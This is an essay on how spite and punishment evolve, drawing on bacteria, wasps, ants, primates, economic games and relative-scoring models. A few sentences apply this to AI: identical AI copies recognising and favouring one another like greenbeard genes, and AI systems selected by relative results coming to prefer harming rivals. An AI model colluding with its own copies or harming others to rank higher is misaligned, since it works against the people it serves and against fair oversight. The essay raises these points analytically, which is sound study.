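Local competition works against altruism but can favour spite. A group of altruists may produce many young, but that helps only if the young can take places from other groups. Spiteful individuals cause their group to produce fewer young, so they do badly when the whole population competes together. They can do well when success depends on beating their immediate neighbours, as it does for players in a game scored by rank.

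Gardner works this out for bacteria that release toxins. Suppose a fraction k of the bacteria in a group are clones of the producer and immune to its toxin, and the toxin gene is rare in the wider population. The producer's relatedness to the susceptible bacteria is then

R = −ak/(1 − ak)

If all competition is global, R is zero and selection never favors releasing toxin. If half the group are clones, R is −1/3 when half of competition is local and −1 when all competition is local.

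The share of clones also matters because it affects how many group members the toxin can harm. The table assumes that half of competition is local, that releasing toxin does 1 unit of harm to the releaser, and that it would do 10 units of harm if everybody in the group were susceptible.

| Clones in the group | Harm to the others | R | Benefit to the toxin gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | −0.03 | 0.24 |
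| 50% | 5 | −0.33 | 1.67 |
| 95% | 0.5 | −0.90 | 0.45 |

The benefit exceeds the cost only in the middle row, because strangers take most of the resources that the killing frees when clones are scarce, and there are few strangers to kill when nearly everyone is a clone.

Gardner's formula counts the actor as one of its own clones, so some of the benefit returns to the actor. The anthropologist Robert Boyd had objected in 1982 that such a return makes much supposed spite selfish. Gardner replied that it doesn't, because the negative relatedness in the formula already accounts for the return. West, who co-wrote the 2004 paper, later took the opposite position as one of Patel's co-authors. The disagreement hardly matters for bacteria, since one cell among millions of clones gets almost none of the benefit itself. It matters a great deal when a few male fig wasps fight inside one fig. Gardner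 treated these fights as possible spite if males can recognize their brothers, which nobody had tested. If they can't, Patel and colleagues think the fights are better described as extreme selfishness.

### Hurting strangers or helping kin?

In 1975 the biologist E. O. Wilson described spite differently from Hamilton. Hamilton had concentrated on the victim's negative relatedness. Wilson, who thought negative relatedness implausible, argued that a harmful act could spread if it helped a close relative of the actor enough. Biologists came to treat *Hamiltonian spite* and *Wilsonian spite* as two kinds. Gardner's version of the rule has room for both:

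R1B + R2D > C

Here R1 is relatedness to the victim, R2 is relatedness to a third party, and D is any benefit the act gives that third party directly, beyond weaker competition.

In many ants, bees and wasps, workers often can't mate but can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. Other workers eat these eggs. Workers are more closely related to their brothers, the queen's sons, than to their nephews, the sons of other workers. Earlier writers called egg-eating Wilsonian because it leaves more food for the brothers. Gardner pointed out that the young males compete within a single colony. A nephew is less related to the worker than the average male there, so its relatedness to her is negative and egg-eating is Hamiltonian as well.

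Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter argue in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism* that the two kinds are a single process. If the number of places is fixed, any costly act that lowers the fitness of less related individuals must raise the fitness of more related ones. For example, in a group of four adults, two from a grey family and two from a white one, each adult would normally have two young. If a grey adult gives up one of its young to destroy both of a white adult's, grey young outnumber white young by three to two. The ratio would be the same, six to four, if the grey adult instead gave up one of its young to help its grey relative raise five.

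They also show that a single behaviour can easily shift from selfishness to spite. In their model, young animals harm immigrants to their group but spare those born there. I use the case they plot, with five breeding adults per group and a cost equal to 15% of the harm done.

If fewer than about 19% of young leave their birth group, harming immigrants is selfish, because the attackers' parent ends up with more surviving offspring. Between about 19% and 35%, it is spiteful, because the parent loses on balance but its relatives in the group gain enough for the trait to spread. Above 35%, selection acts against harming immigrants. An observer could not tell from the attacks alone whether they were selfish or spiteful.

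### Bacteria that poison their rivals

The best experimental evidence comes from bacteria, because researchers can control which bacteria live together and which compete. Many species make *bacteriocins*, toxins that mostly kill members of the same species. The toxin gene sits beside a gene for immunity, so clones of the producer survive. In many species, a cell has to burst to release the toxin.

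Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, used two strains of the bacterium, one that makes a toxin called pyocin S2 and one that the toxin kills. They divided each population among six tubes, with equal numbers of the two strains overall. In some populations each tube held only one strain, so the producers had no susceptible cells to kill, while in others each tube held both.

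The team varied the scale of competition separately. They made it global by mixing the contents of all six tubes before choosing bacteria for the next round, so tubes with more growth contributed more bacteria. They made it local by taking the same number of colonies from each tube, so a strain could gain only by outgrowing others in its tube. The toxin producers did better when the strains shared tubes and when competition was local, as the theory predicts.

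The equal starting numbers made this a demanding test, because in the team's model local competition helps producers most when they are rare. If making the toxin reduces a producer's growth by 1% and the toxin reduces its victims' growth by 10%, producers under global competition gain only once they exceed 10% of the population, but under fully local competition they gain at any frequency. The difference shrinks as producers become more common and disappears at 55%.

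The two strains differed in more than the toxin, so the producer's success might have had another cause. To check this, Inglis, Brown and Buckling (2012), in *SPITE VERSUS CHEATS*, also used a mutant of the producer strain that lacked a working toxin gene. They tested the producer and the mutant against the susceptible strain at starting frequencies from 0.1% to 99.9%. The producer's advantage peaked at intermediate frequencies. The mutant had no such peak and did only slightly worse as it became more common, which suggests that the toxin caused the producer's peak.

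They then replaced the susceptible strain with mutants that had largely stopped making a molecule that collects iron for all nearby bacteria. Against these cheats, the toxin producer did best at higher frequencies than before. When most of the bacteria are toxin producers, which still make the iron-collecting molecule, the population grows fast, so making toxin slows them proportionally less.

Bacteria that kill each other with toxins should grow more slowly and do less damage to their host. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and experiments, reports two studies in which mixed infections of toxin-producing parasites killed fewer hosts than single-strain infections.

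*The adaptive evolution of virulence* gives the same explanation as the table above, that toxin production should peak when a host contains a mixture of clones and strangers.

Whether all this is spite in the strict sense depends on what happens to the cell that makes the toxin. A cell that bursts loses all its future offspring, and only its clones can benefit. Biologists suspect, but have not established, that cells must burst to release pyocin S2. If a cell can survive releasing it, the cell loses only the energy it used, though its own share of the freed resources would still be minute. Lehmann and colleagues note that the label also depends on whether the actor is taken to be the cell or the whole clone. If it is the clone, the killing is selfish, because the clone as a whole gains from it.

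### Soldier larvae in parasitoid wasps

The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* typically lays one male and one female egg in a host insect. Each egg divides into many genetically identical embryos, so the host contains a set of identical brothers and a set of identical sisters. There isn't enough food for all of them, and some larvae develop early into soldiers. Most soldiers are female, and they often kill their brothers.

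A soldier's brothers are close relatives by ordinary standards, but its sisters in the same brood are genetically identical to it. If the sisters take all the food that the killing frees, Q2 is 1. Suppose Q1 is 0.25 for brothers, the soldier gives up 1 unit of fitness and the brothers lose 3. The sisters then gain 4, and the total effect on the soldier's genes is −1 − 0.75 + 4 = 2.25. The soldier's sacrifice causes no net loss to its genes, because an identical sister takes its place.

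Gardner, Hardy and colleagues (2007), in *Spiteful soldiers and sex ratio conflict in polyembryonic parasitoid wasps*, modelled this conflict and concluded that the soldiers serve mainly to shift the balance between brothers and sisters, and less to defend the brood against competitors. Their model predicts fiercer conflict where wasps mate with non-relatives, since inbreeding makes brothers and sisters more alike. They class the soldiers as spiteful but concede that the label is partly a choice of words, because the same behaviour is altruism towards the sisters. Calling it spite at least draws attention to which wasps the soldiers kill, which researchers can observe.

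### Fire ants and marker genes

An animal can direct harm at individuals that lack its genes without knowing which ones are its relatives. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its bearers a visible mark and also makes them treat others with the mark better. Richard Dawkins used a green beard as an example, and biologists call these genes *greenbeards*. Two animals with the mark may share no other genes by descent. The toxin and immunity genes of bacteria work this way, with immunity as the mark.

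Gardner and West, in *GREENBEARDS*, describe a harmful greenbeard in red fire ants. Workers carrying the b version of a gene called Gp-9 smell whether a prospective queen carries it too, and decapitate her if she doesn't. The workers lose little by this, and the surviving queens pass on b.

It is hard for such a gene to spread while it is rare. If a fraction p of the population carries it, a carrier's relatedness to non-carriers is −p/(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is small. If carriers attack only non-carriers, selection favours the attacks when the harm divided by the cost exceeds (1 − p)/p. When 1% carry the gene, the harm must be more than 99 times the cost. At 10% it must be more than 9 times the cost, and at 50% it need only exceed the cost. Local competition can help overcome this problem, because where only a few queens compete, chance alone may make b common among them even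 though it is very rare in the species.

A gene that gets past the barrier tends to spread to everyone, leaving no victims. Biologists can still see the killing in fire ants because ants that inherit b from both parents die, which keeps the other version in the population. Selection would also favour cheats, workers that had the right smell but avoided the cost by leaving the killing to others. Gardner and West therefore expect greenbeards mostly in microbes, where the mark and the behaviour are hard to separate, and doubt that they matter much in humans. That doubt would not apply to identical copies of an AI model if they could recognize and favour one another.

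### Spite that spreads by imitation

Kinship is one way to make spiteful individuals hurt others more often than they hurt each other. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021) found another way that doesn't involve relatedness. They simulated 50 agents that choose whom to visit and learn from the results.

When two "social" agents meet, each gets 1. A "spiteful" agent gives up c to reduce its partner's payoff by b, with payoffs scaled so that b + c = 1. If b = 0.9 and c = 0.1, a spiteful agent that meets a social one gets 0.9 and leaves its partner with 0.1. Two spiteful agents each get 0. An agent gets more by being social, whatever its partner does.

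After each visit, the visitor becomes more likely to return to partners who gave it a good payoff. Occasionally an agent compares its average payoff per meeting with another agent's, and copies the other agent's behaviour if the other's payoff was higher. Social and spiteful agents both soon learn to visit social agents. Spiteful agents therefore rarely meet each other, but social agents can't stop spiteful ones from visiting them.

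A simplified version shows why spite then spreads. A single spiteful agent visits one social agent, nobody visits it, and it averages 0.9. Its victim gets 0.1 from that meeting and 1 from each of two meetings with social agents, on average, for a mean of 0.7. The victim sees that the spiteful agent is doing better and copies it. This happens whenever 3b − c > 2, which with this scaling means that the harm must be more than three times the cost. Each agent that turns spiteful makes others more likely to do the same, until all are spiteful and get nothing.

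Earlier theory held that spite could spread only if individuals met the opposite type more often than chance by more than c/b. In this model, spite can spread even when agents on average meet their own type more often than chance. That average combines social agents, who mostly meet each other, with spiteful agents, who mostly meet social ones.

The result depends heavily on how the agents copy. The victim earns 2.1 in total from its three meetings, while the spiteful agent earns 0.9, and when Fulker and colleagues had agents compare total payoffs, spite quickly died out. Spite also failed to take over when agents were very slow to forget old partners. With a rule closer to biological reproduction, it still emerged often, but less reliably. Offspring numbers usually depend more on total resources than on the average gain per meeting, so the model explains how a spiteful habit spreads among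 imitators more convincingly than it explains how natural selection produces one.

### Why spite is rare

Watson and colleagues suggest that there are few situations in which hurting others is the best way to help one's relatives. An animal that feeds its sister helps a relative directly, but injuring a stranger may benefit any of the stranger's competitors, most of which are usually not the animal's relatives.

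When competition is local enough for relatives to benefit from a victim's loss, the actor often benefits too, which makes the act selfish. The act stays spiteful only if the actor can gain little from it. The best candidates are therefore sterile insects and single cells in enormous clones. Few birds or mammals qualify, since most may still breed later.

Spite may have been somewhat more common than it looks, because once everyone carries a marker gene that harms non-carriers, there are no victims left to observe. But such genes can hardly explain why people harm others when doing so also harms themselves. A person who does this can usually still have children and will often meet the victim or the onlookers again, so a later benefit to that person is a more likely explanation than negative relatedness.

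## Punishment and revenge in repeated dealings

A person who harms someone at a loss to themselves may meet the victim again, or someone who saw it happen. The harm can then make up for the loss if it leads those people to behave better next time. Game theorists study this with the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, which means taking advantage of the other.

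| Payoff to a player who | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single meeting, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does. Both players therefore defect and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 if both had cooperated.

Now suppose that after every round there is a 90% chance of another, so that a pairing lasts ten rounds on average. Each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. Two such players average a total of 30 each. A player who defects in the first round gets 5, then 1 per round for an average of nine more rounds, for a total of 14, so the threat of retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile.

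If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating pays when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. If δ is only 0.2, cooperating earns 3.75 and defecting earns 5.25, so the threat fails. It also fails if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both defect in it. Defecting in the round before then costs nothing extra, and the same reasoning runs back to the start.

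### Threats that nobody tests

Retaliating forever is much harsher than deterrence requires. A player who defects once gains 2, then loses 2 in each round of retaliation that takes place. With a 90% chance of another round each time, the defector loses 1.8 on average from one round of retaliation, which is slightly too little to deter defection. The average loss is 3.42 with two rounds, which is enough, and 18 with endless retaliation.

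Yet players who threaten endless retaliation do as well as players who threaten two rounds of it. Both average 30, because nobody defects and nobody has to carry out the threat. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so it can't weaken or preserve a threat that never leads to action. Players who would never retaliate also average 30 in this population, so they could become common by chance, and defectors could then exploit them.

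Harsh threats lower players' payoffs once someone defects, whether by mistake or to test the threat. If each player defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, about one pairing in six will include at least one mistake. From the round after a mistake, players who retaliate forever can expect a payoff of about 10 each, while players who forgive after two rounds can expect about 26.

The behaviour that a threat enforces doesn't have to be useful. Raihani and Bshary note that, in theory, punishment can stabilise any behaviour within a group. Suppose people lose 1 point if they paint their faces and are punished with a loss of 3 points if they don't. Everyone then does better to paint, provided that somebody is willing to punish those who don't.

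### Threats and punishment among animals

Where threats work well, punishments are rare, so biologists have to provoke them. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) describes how Marian Wong and colleagues did this with a small coral-dwelling goby. These fish live in groups where only the largest breed and the rest wait their turn in order of size. Each fish stays clearly smaller than the one above it, and evictions are rare. When the researchers paired fish that were closer in size than any neighbours in a natural group, the larger drove the smaller out. In intact groups, fish stopped eating as they neared the size at which eviction became likely.

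Cant explains such restraint with a bargaining model. Suppose two animals produce a benefit worth 10 by staying together. If they separated, the first would get 1 and the second would get 3. If the first is the stronger bargainer, it can safely take almost 7. If it tries to take 8, the second does better to leave, and the first gets only 1. The threat to leave matters only when the second would otherwise get less than 3, because above that level leaving would hurt both animals.

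Other threats work badly. Dominant female banded mongooses evict subordinates, but the subordinates don't refrain from breeding to avoid it. Eviction is often temporary, and dominants sometimes evict females that haven't bred, so refraining would give subordinates little protection. In a cooperative cichlid fish, helpers that researchers removed for a few hours were attacked or evicted when they returned, and those allowed to stay worked harder. But when researchers prevented helpers from defending the group against a predator, the breeders did not evict them.

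Animals also attack offenders directly to establish rank, discourage cheats, discipline young or prospective mates, and keep others cooperating. Male cleaner fish punish female partners that cheat a client the pair is serving. Male vervet monkeys punish females that start fights with other groups, and females punish males that fail to join in. *Human and nonhuman norms* adds the brown-headed cowbird, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests and may destroy the whole nest if the host rejects the eggs.

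Most animals that punish are dominant. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* attributes this to the larger share of the benefits they receive when others cooperate. They also face less risk of retaliation, which Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoffrey Parker included in their model of punishment. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* tested animals without a steep hierarchy and found that they did not punish partners that had been absent from nursing. The paper identifies only a few cases, across all species, in which punishment stabilises shared care of young.

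Even some of the accepted cases are doubtful. Clutton-Brock and Parker's definition requires the victim of punishment to cooperate more afterwards, but researchers have often seen only that the victim stops what it was doing. Some biologists prefer to call such cases harassment. The goby's evictions don't fit the definition either, because the larger fish benefits simply by getting rid of a rival.

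### Revenge in chimpanzees and capuchins

Experiments on captive primates have tried to separate retaliation for an offence from dislike of another's good fortune. In *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) gave a chimpanzee a rope that collapsed a sliding table and sent the food on it out of reach. According to Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed*, chimpanzees almost never pulled the rope while they were eating, but they pulled it 50% of the time when a second chimpanzee stole the food by sliding the table away.

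Kenneally reports in *Simian crime and punishment* that chimpanzees also pulled the rope about 30% of the time when they could see food but not reach it, whether or not another chimpanzee was eating it. Much of the pulling may therefore have been frustration or play. Theft raised the rate about 20 percentage points above this baseline.

Kristin Leimgruber, Alexandra Rosati and Laurie Santos ran a similar experiment on capuchin monkeys, with sweet breakfast cereal as the food. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Spite and malice and monkeys* describes one condition in which a partner stole the tray and another in which a human took it from the first monkey and gave it to the partner. The capuchins pulled the rope in both. The study's abstract, printed in Marginal Revolution's *Capuchin monkeys punish those who have more* (2016), reports that they did so only when it hurt a partner who had just gained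 the food. This counts against frustration as the cause.

Capuchins are more distant relatives of humans than chimpanzees are, so the human dislike of others' advantages need not come from a recent common ancestor. The two species may also differ less than these results suggest. *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* reported later experiments in which chimpanzees were as likely to perform a simple action when it denied a partner food as when it provided food. Their interest soon faded in both cases. They understood what the action did but seemed indifferent to its effect on the partner, so a single pull of a rope is not enough to infer a motive.

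### Why anger instead of calculation

An animal that gets angry and retaliates against every food thief can do better than one that tries to work out when retaliation is worthwhile. Suppose retaliating takes effort equivalent to 2 units of food and prevents later thefts worth 5 units, but only if the thief would otherwise come back, as four in five would. The angry animal gains 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2 units per theft on average. An animal that retaliated only against thieves it expected to return would gain 2.4 units if it identified them perfectly, but less than 2 if it missed more than one in six of them.

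Among neighbours that meet often, an animal that angers quickly could do better than one that tries to predict whether retaliating will benefit it. The angry animal needs no idea of deterrence, just as a gull can remove eggshells from its nest without knowing about predators. Visible anger may also discourage offences in advance, because others can see that the animal will retaliate even when it would lose less by holding back.

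If revenge evolved this way, people should want it even where it can't deter anyone, and they do. Raihani and Bshary collect experiments in which people paid to punish strangers they would meet only once, partners they had already decided to leave, and players who would never learn of the punishment. In a study that described offenders and asked what punishment they deserved, participants gave little weight to whether the offender was likely to reoffend. People also punish harm that nobody intended, including harm caused by chance.

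People nevertheless often give deterrence as their reason for punishing, and it somewhat influences what they do. They are more willing to punish someone who cheated a third person if they believe that person would also harm them. In one game, players punished unhelpful partners more when future partners would hear about it, and those partners helped known punishers more.

A common explanation for pointless punishment is that human emotions evolved in small groups, where few meetings were anonymous or final, and misfire in a laboratory. This explanation is incomplete, because players in several experiments punished more in the last round than in earlier ones, which shows they had noticed that the game was ending. They may have held back earlier for fear of retaliation, which was no longer possible after the final round. If so, they were sensibly protecting themselves while acting on an urge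 to punish that no longer had any use as deterrence.

### Paying to punish

Most experiments on human punishment use a *public goods game*. Suppose four players each receive 20 coins, and every coin put into a shared pot pays 0.4 coins to each player. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32. If one player keeps her 20 coins while the others contribute, she ends up with 44 and they each get 24. Suppose each player can then pay 1 coin to reduce another player's total by 3. If the three contributors each spend 3 coins punishing the free-rider, they are left with 21 each and she is left with 17, which is less than the 32 she would have had by contributing.

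But each contributor would prefer that the other two pay for the punishment. In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) strengthened the temptation not to punish by shuffling the groups after every round, so that a punisher never benefited from the free-rider's later improvement. People still punished free-riders out of anger, and contributions were higher when punishment was possible. Fehr and Gächter called this punishment altruistic because it benefits strangers at the punisher's expense.

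Raihani and Bshary doubt that punishment reforms free-riders as often as this suggests. Many people contribute more because others do, and several studies that controlled for this found that being punished had no further effect. In one experiment, the threat of punishment increased the number of free-riders. Total contributions still rose, because people who were already willing to cooperate gave more when they expected the threat to make others contribute.

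Shuffling also prevents punished players from taking revenge. When they can identify the punisher, they often retaliate, and the group may finish with less money than if nobody had been able to punish. Harsher penalties don't reliably help. Raihani and Bshary cite a study of more than 100,000 people convicted of violent crimes, in which prison sentences were no better than probation at preventing further offences.

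### Punishing the generous

In public goods games, some players punish people who contributed more than they did. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran these games with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. In some groups this cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment. Punishment of high contributors was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law.

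*Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* contrasts students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich, who soon began investing together, with students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, who often punished generous players. Sixteen groups are too few to tell which feature of a society matters. Some of what looks like hostility to generosity could be revenge, because a generous player who is punished in one round may punish the presumed culprits in the next.

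Raihani and Bshary suggest that people also punish to get ahead, or at least to avoid falling behind. A player who spends 1 coin to take 3 from someone else improves their relative position by 2. Spending 1 coin to take 1 leaves the gap unchanged, and in experiments with that price, people very rarely punish cooperators.

Raihani and Katherine McAuliffe ran an experiment to separate the dislike of being robbed from the dislike of being worse off than the thief. One player could steal from another, and the victim always lost the same amount. In different conditions, the thief ended up poorer than the victim, equally rich or richer. Victims punished mainly when the thief ended up richer. In another experiment, people preferred punishments that made the two payoffs equal, but when no punishment could do that, they often chose the harshest one available.

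Where competition is local, a motive to punish could have evolved even if punishment improved nobody's behaviour, because harming a neighbour can benefit the punisher by weakening a competitor.

### Doubts about third parties

Experimenters have also found people willing to pay to punish someone who has cheated a stranger. This *third-party punishment* has no clear parallel in chimpanzees, which did not collapse the table when a thief took another chimpanzee's food. Third-party punishment would be an important support for human cooperation if people did it routinely.

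Raihani and Bshary report that people outside the laboratory are often unwilling to punish when they have the chance, and that members of small-scale societies are less willing to punish even in experiments. Punishing may be the only way to respond to a cheat in an experimental game, but in ordinary life people can refuse to help the offender later, avoid him, expel him from the group, or arrange compensation for the victim. These options are usually easier and less likely to start a feud.

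The Turkana, semi-nomadic herders in northern Kenya, are a possible exception. Men of the same age group beat a companion who stays away from a raid or shows cowardice. But nobody has been able to compare these raids with raids in which no punishment was possible, and the men have other reasons to fight, including captured livestock and better marriage prospects.

### Destroying other people's money

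Punishment responds to a real or imagined offence, but economists have also tested whether people will harm someone who has done nothing to them. In 2001 Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald concluded that people would pay to destroy other people's money. They found no link between a player's wealth and willingness to do this, although people in later experiments tended to direct such harm at high earners.

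Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, gave people repeated chances to harm an anonymous person at no cost to themselves and without the victim finding out. Most either never did so or did as much damage as they could, a split that an average would hide, and they were consistent from one trial to the next.

Watson and colleagues think experiments of this kind exaggerate human spite. Harm that costs nothing doesn't show that people will make a sacrifice to hurt someone. Many experiments also let participants either do harm or do nothing, so a participant who is bored or curious can only try doing harm, and one who would like to give money away can't. Journals may also be more likely to publish experiments that find spite.

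To avoid these problems, Watson and colleagues ran an online experiment in which helping and harming cost the same. The 346 participants first earned points in a short game. They could then spend up to 10 points to change an anonymous partner's score, and each point spent added 3 or took 3 away. The points were worth real money. The partner was actually a computer program and could not respond.

| Choice | Share of participants |
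|---|---|
| Raised the partner's score | 66.5% |
| Left it alone | 25.1% |
| Lowered it | 8.4% |

The team had predicted that 10% to 40% would lower it. Only 8.4% (29 people) did, and even that figure may be too high. Only 16 of the 29 answered a later question about what they had done, and seven of those answered wrongly, either because they had misunderstood the task or didn't want to admit it.

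Before choosing, most participants read an invented report of what earlier players had done. Those told that others had lowered their partners' scores gave less than those told that others had raised them, but on average they still gave, and few became spiteful.

The low rate doesn't prove that other experiments found higher rates because of the options they offered. Watson and colleagues didn't run a harm-or-nothing version for comparison, and they concede that calling the other player a "partner" may have encouraged kindness. One earlier experiment that offered only harm or nothing also found a rate of about 10% when players couldn't disguise the damage as bad luck. The partner in the new experiment hadn't provoked the player, so the result is weak evidence of how people behave when they are angry or competing. It suggests that few people will pay to hurt a stranger for no reason when they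 could just as easily help.

### Turning down unfair offers

Many people give up money to hurt someone in the ultimatum game, where rejecting a low offer leaves both players with nothing. The people who reject low offers aren't especially fair themselves, so anger at unfairness may not fully explain their choice. *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* compared people's rejections with their choices in a third-party punishment game and seven games that involved no strategy. People who rejected unfair offers and also punished those who had wronged others were generous in the seven games, while people who rejected unfair offers to themselves but didn't punish on behalf of others behaved selfishly.

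*Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game* (Jensen, Call and Tomasello, 2007) found that chimpanzees don't turn down unfair offers in this way. *Theft in an ultimatum game* (Kaiser, Jensen and colleagues) added theft to the game and found both chimpanzees and bonobos insensitive to unfairness. Chimpanzees did take revenge at the sliding table, but there the thief had already taken the food, so pulling the rope meant giving up almost nothing. In the ultimatum game, revenge would have meant giving up food they could still eat.

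Two recent models explore how spiteful play in the ultimatum game could spread. In both, a spiteful strategy combines a low offer with a high demand, so deals often fail and both sides lose. Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026), in *Stochastic ultimatum game*, model an owner and a worker repeatedly negotiating over a renewable resource, such as a fishery. If they agree, they harvest some of the resource, and if they don't, it has time to recover.

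A fast-growing resource recovers even while the players harvest it, and fair deals mostly prevail. A slow-growing one recovers only when negotiations fail. Spite then dominates while the resource is scarce, the failed deals let it grow back, and repeated dealings favour fairness once it is plentiful. This can happen even if the players don't care about the resource or want each other to lose. A refusal that wins a better offer in a later round is also closer to punishment than to spite.

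*Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) divides players into prejudiced and unprejudiced. Prejudiced players treat each other better than they treat outsiders, by an amount e. A spiteful player normally offers 0.1 of the prize and demands 0.5. When two prejudiced spiteful players meet, each raises the offer to 0.1 + e and lowers the demand to 0.5 − e. With e = 0.15, they offer 0.25 and demand 0.35, so they still reject each other's offers. With e = 0.25, they offer 0.35 and demand 0.25, so they reach a deal.

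The share of spiteful players jumps suddenly when e rises above 0.2. The jump makes sense because spiteful players then trade profitably with each other while still making low offers to everyone else. Their success depends on sparing their own kind, as it does for fire ants that kill only queens without the right smell. The model shows that hostility to outsiders can spread when it comes with enough favouritism towards insiders, but not that prejudice makes people spiteful in general.

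## When a preference for others' loss beats plain self-interest

Spiteful players in the ultimatum-game models follow fixed rules about what to offer and what to accept. Economists have also studied selection on players' preferences. Each player chooses the action that best serves its preference, given what the other player is like, and the outcome, in money, food or offspring, determines how common that preference becomes. Economists call this the *indirect evolutionary approach* because selection changes behaviour only by changing preferences.

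Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, point out that a preference can also spread without genes, when parents teach it, people imitate whoever does well, or successful players take part in more interactions. The same mathematics applies to all of these, and it would also apply to AI systems that people keep or discard according to their results.

The usual way to describe such a preference is to say that a player tries to maximize

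U = own payoff − s × rival's payoff

A player with s = 0 is purely self-interested. A positive s is a spiteful preference, so a player with s = 0.5 will give up 1 point to make the rival lose more than 2. A negative s means goodwill towards the rival.

A player with a positive s can do better than a self-interested player (s = 0) if selection compares players with each other, or if rivals behave differently because they know that player wants them to lose. Otherwise, s = 0 should win, because selection counts only a player's own payoff and only the self-interested player tries to maximize it.

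### Scoring players against each other

Suppose an act lowers the actor's score by 1 point and one rival's by 3. Selection based on the actor's own score never favors this act, but selection based on how that score compares with the others' average may, because the rival's loss lowers the average by 3/(N − 1) in a group of N players. The actor's net gain relative to that average is 3/(N − 1) − 1.

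| Players | Fall in the others' average | Actor's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | +2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The act is advantageous with two or three players, but not with four or more. In general, with N players, harm is advantageous when it is more than N − 1 times the actor's own loss. The same threshold applies to animals competing for a fixed number of places in a small population.

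Schaffer (1988) built this into evolutionary game theory in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*. Maynard Smith's original definition of a stable strategy assumed an infinite population, where one player's actions can't change the others' average payoff. Schaffer found that in a finite population, where they can, the stable player acts both to raise its own payoff and to lower its competitors', and it puts more weight on lowering theirs when the population is smaller. Comparing a player with the average of the others amounts to setting s at 1/(N − 1) for each rival in a population of N, which is 1 with two players and 0.01 with 101.

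Harming others can still help a player in a large group if the harm reaches every rival. An act that takes 3 points from each rival lowers their average by 3, however many there are. Harm can also help when selection keeps only the top scorer. Suppose a player with 49 points gives up 1 point to lower the leader's score from 50 to 47. That player takes first place with 48, even among a hundred players, as long as nobody else has more than 48.

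Firms can meet these conditions too. Suppose two firms sell the same product, production is free, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they make. If each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Neither could earn more by changing its own output alone. If one firm raises its output to 6 units, the price drops to 2. That firm then earns 12, which is 4 less than before, while its rival earns 8, which is 8 less.

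The economist Milton Friedman argued that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximized profit. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) showed that this argument can fail when firms are large enough to affect each other. A firm that harms its rivals more than itself lowers its own chance of survival, but is still more likely to survive than they are. Whether this helps the firm depends on what causes firms to fail. In the example, both firms close if any firm earning less than 14 goes bankrupt, but the firm that flooded the market survives if investors keep the more profitable of the two.

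The same logic can make peace harder to reach. Suppose two equally strong countries dispute a resource worth 10, and war would cost each of them 2. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 3 from fighting. A self-interested country would accept any share of at least 3. If selection depends only on how a country does relative to its rival, the country would refuse any share below 5, because war would leave the two equal on average. If there is a third country that stays out of the dispute, the smallest acceptable share is about 4.3. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) reaches a similar result in a fuller model. When there are few countries, preferences that are stable in Schaffer's sense lead them to reject more of the possible peaceful divisions. *Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict* (Konrad and Morath, 2011)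 found that altruism within a group can be stable alongside spite towards a rival group.

Under relative scoring, an actor can gain by harming others even if it loses points itself, because finishing ahead of them earns it more copies or more reward. Such harm is selfish and needn't come from a spiteful preference. A player who only wants to finish first, as in chess, would often choose the same act. Macé and colleagues describe a wish to harm others as a direct proxy for reward in such settings, and suggest selecting AI systems by absolute performance instead.

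### Winning concessions in a game of Chicken

A spiteful preference can also raise a player's absolute score. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. It has the same structure as the Hawk-Dove game, so this example uses the earlier payoffs. The last column of this table gives the value of each outcome to a player with s = 0.5.

| What happens | Player's payoff | Rival's payoff | Value to a player with s = 0.5 |
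|---|---|---|---|
| Both attack | −3 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Player yields, rival attacks | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Player attacks, rival yields | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both yield | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A self-interested player yields to a determined attacker, because 0 is better than −3. The spiteful player would rather fight, because −1.5 is better than −2, and also prefers to attack a rival who yields, so this player attacks whatever the rival does. A self-interested rival who knows this gets 0 by yielding and −3 by fighting, so the rival yields and the spiteful player gets 4. Two self-interested players who can't predict each other average 1.2, as the hawks and doves did.

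The preference works as a threat only if s is above 3/7, or about 0.43. With a milder dislike, such as s = 0.2, a fight is worth −2.4 to the player and yielding is worth −0.8, so the player would give way to a determined rival.

Heifetz and colleagues trace the general idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that a player can gain by being bound to a rule that looks irrational. Robert Frank later argued that emotions such as anger can bind people in this way.

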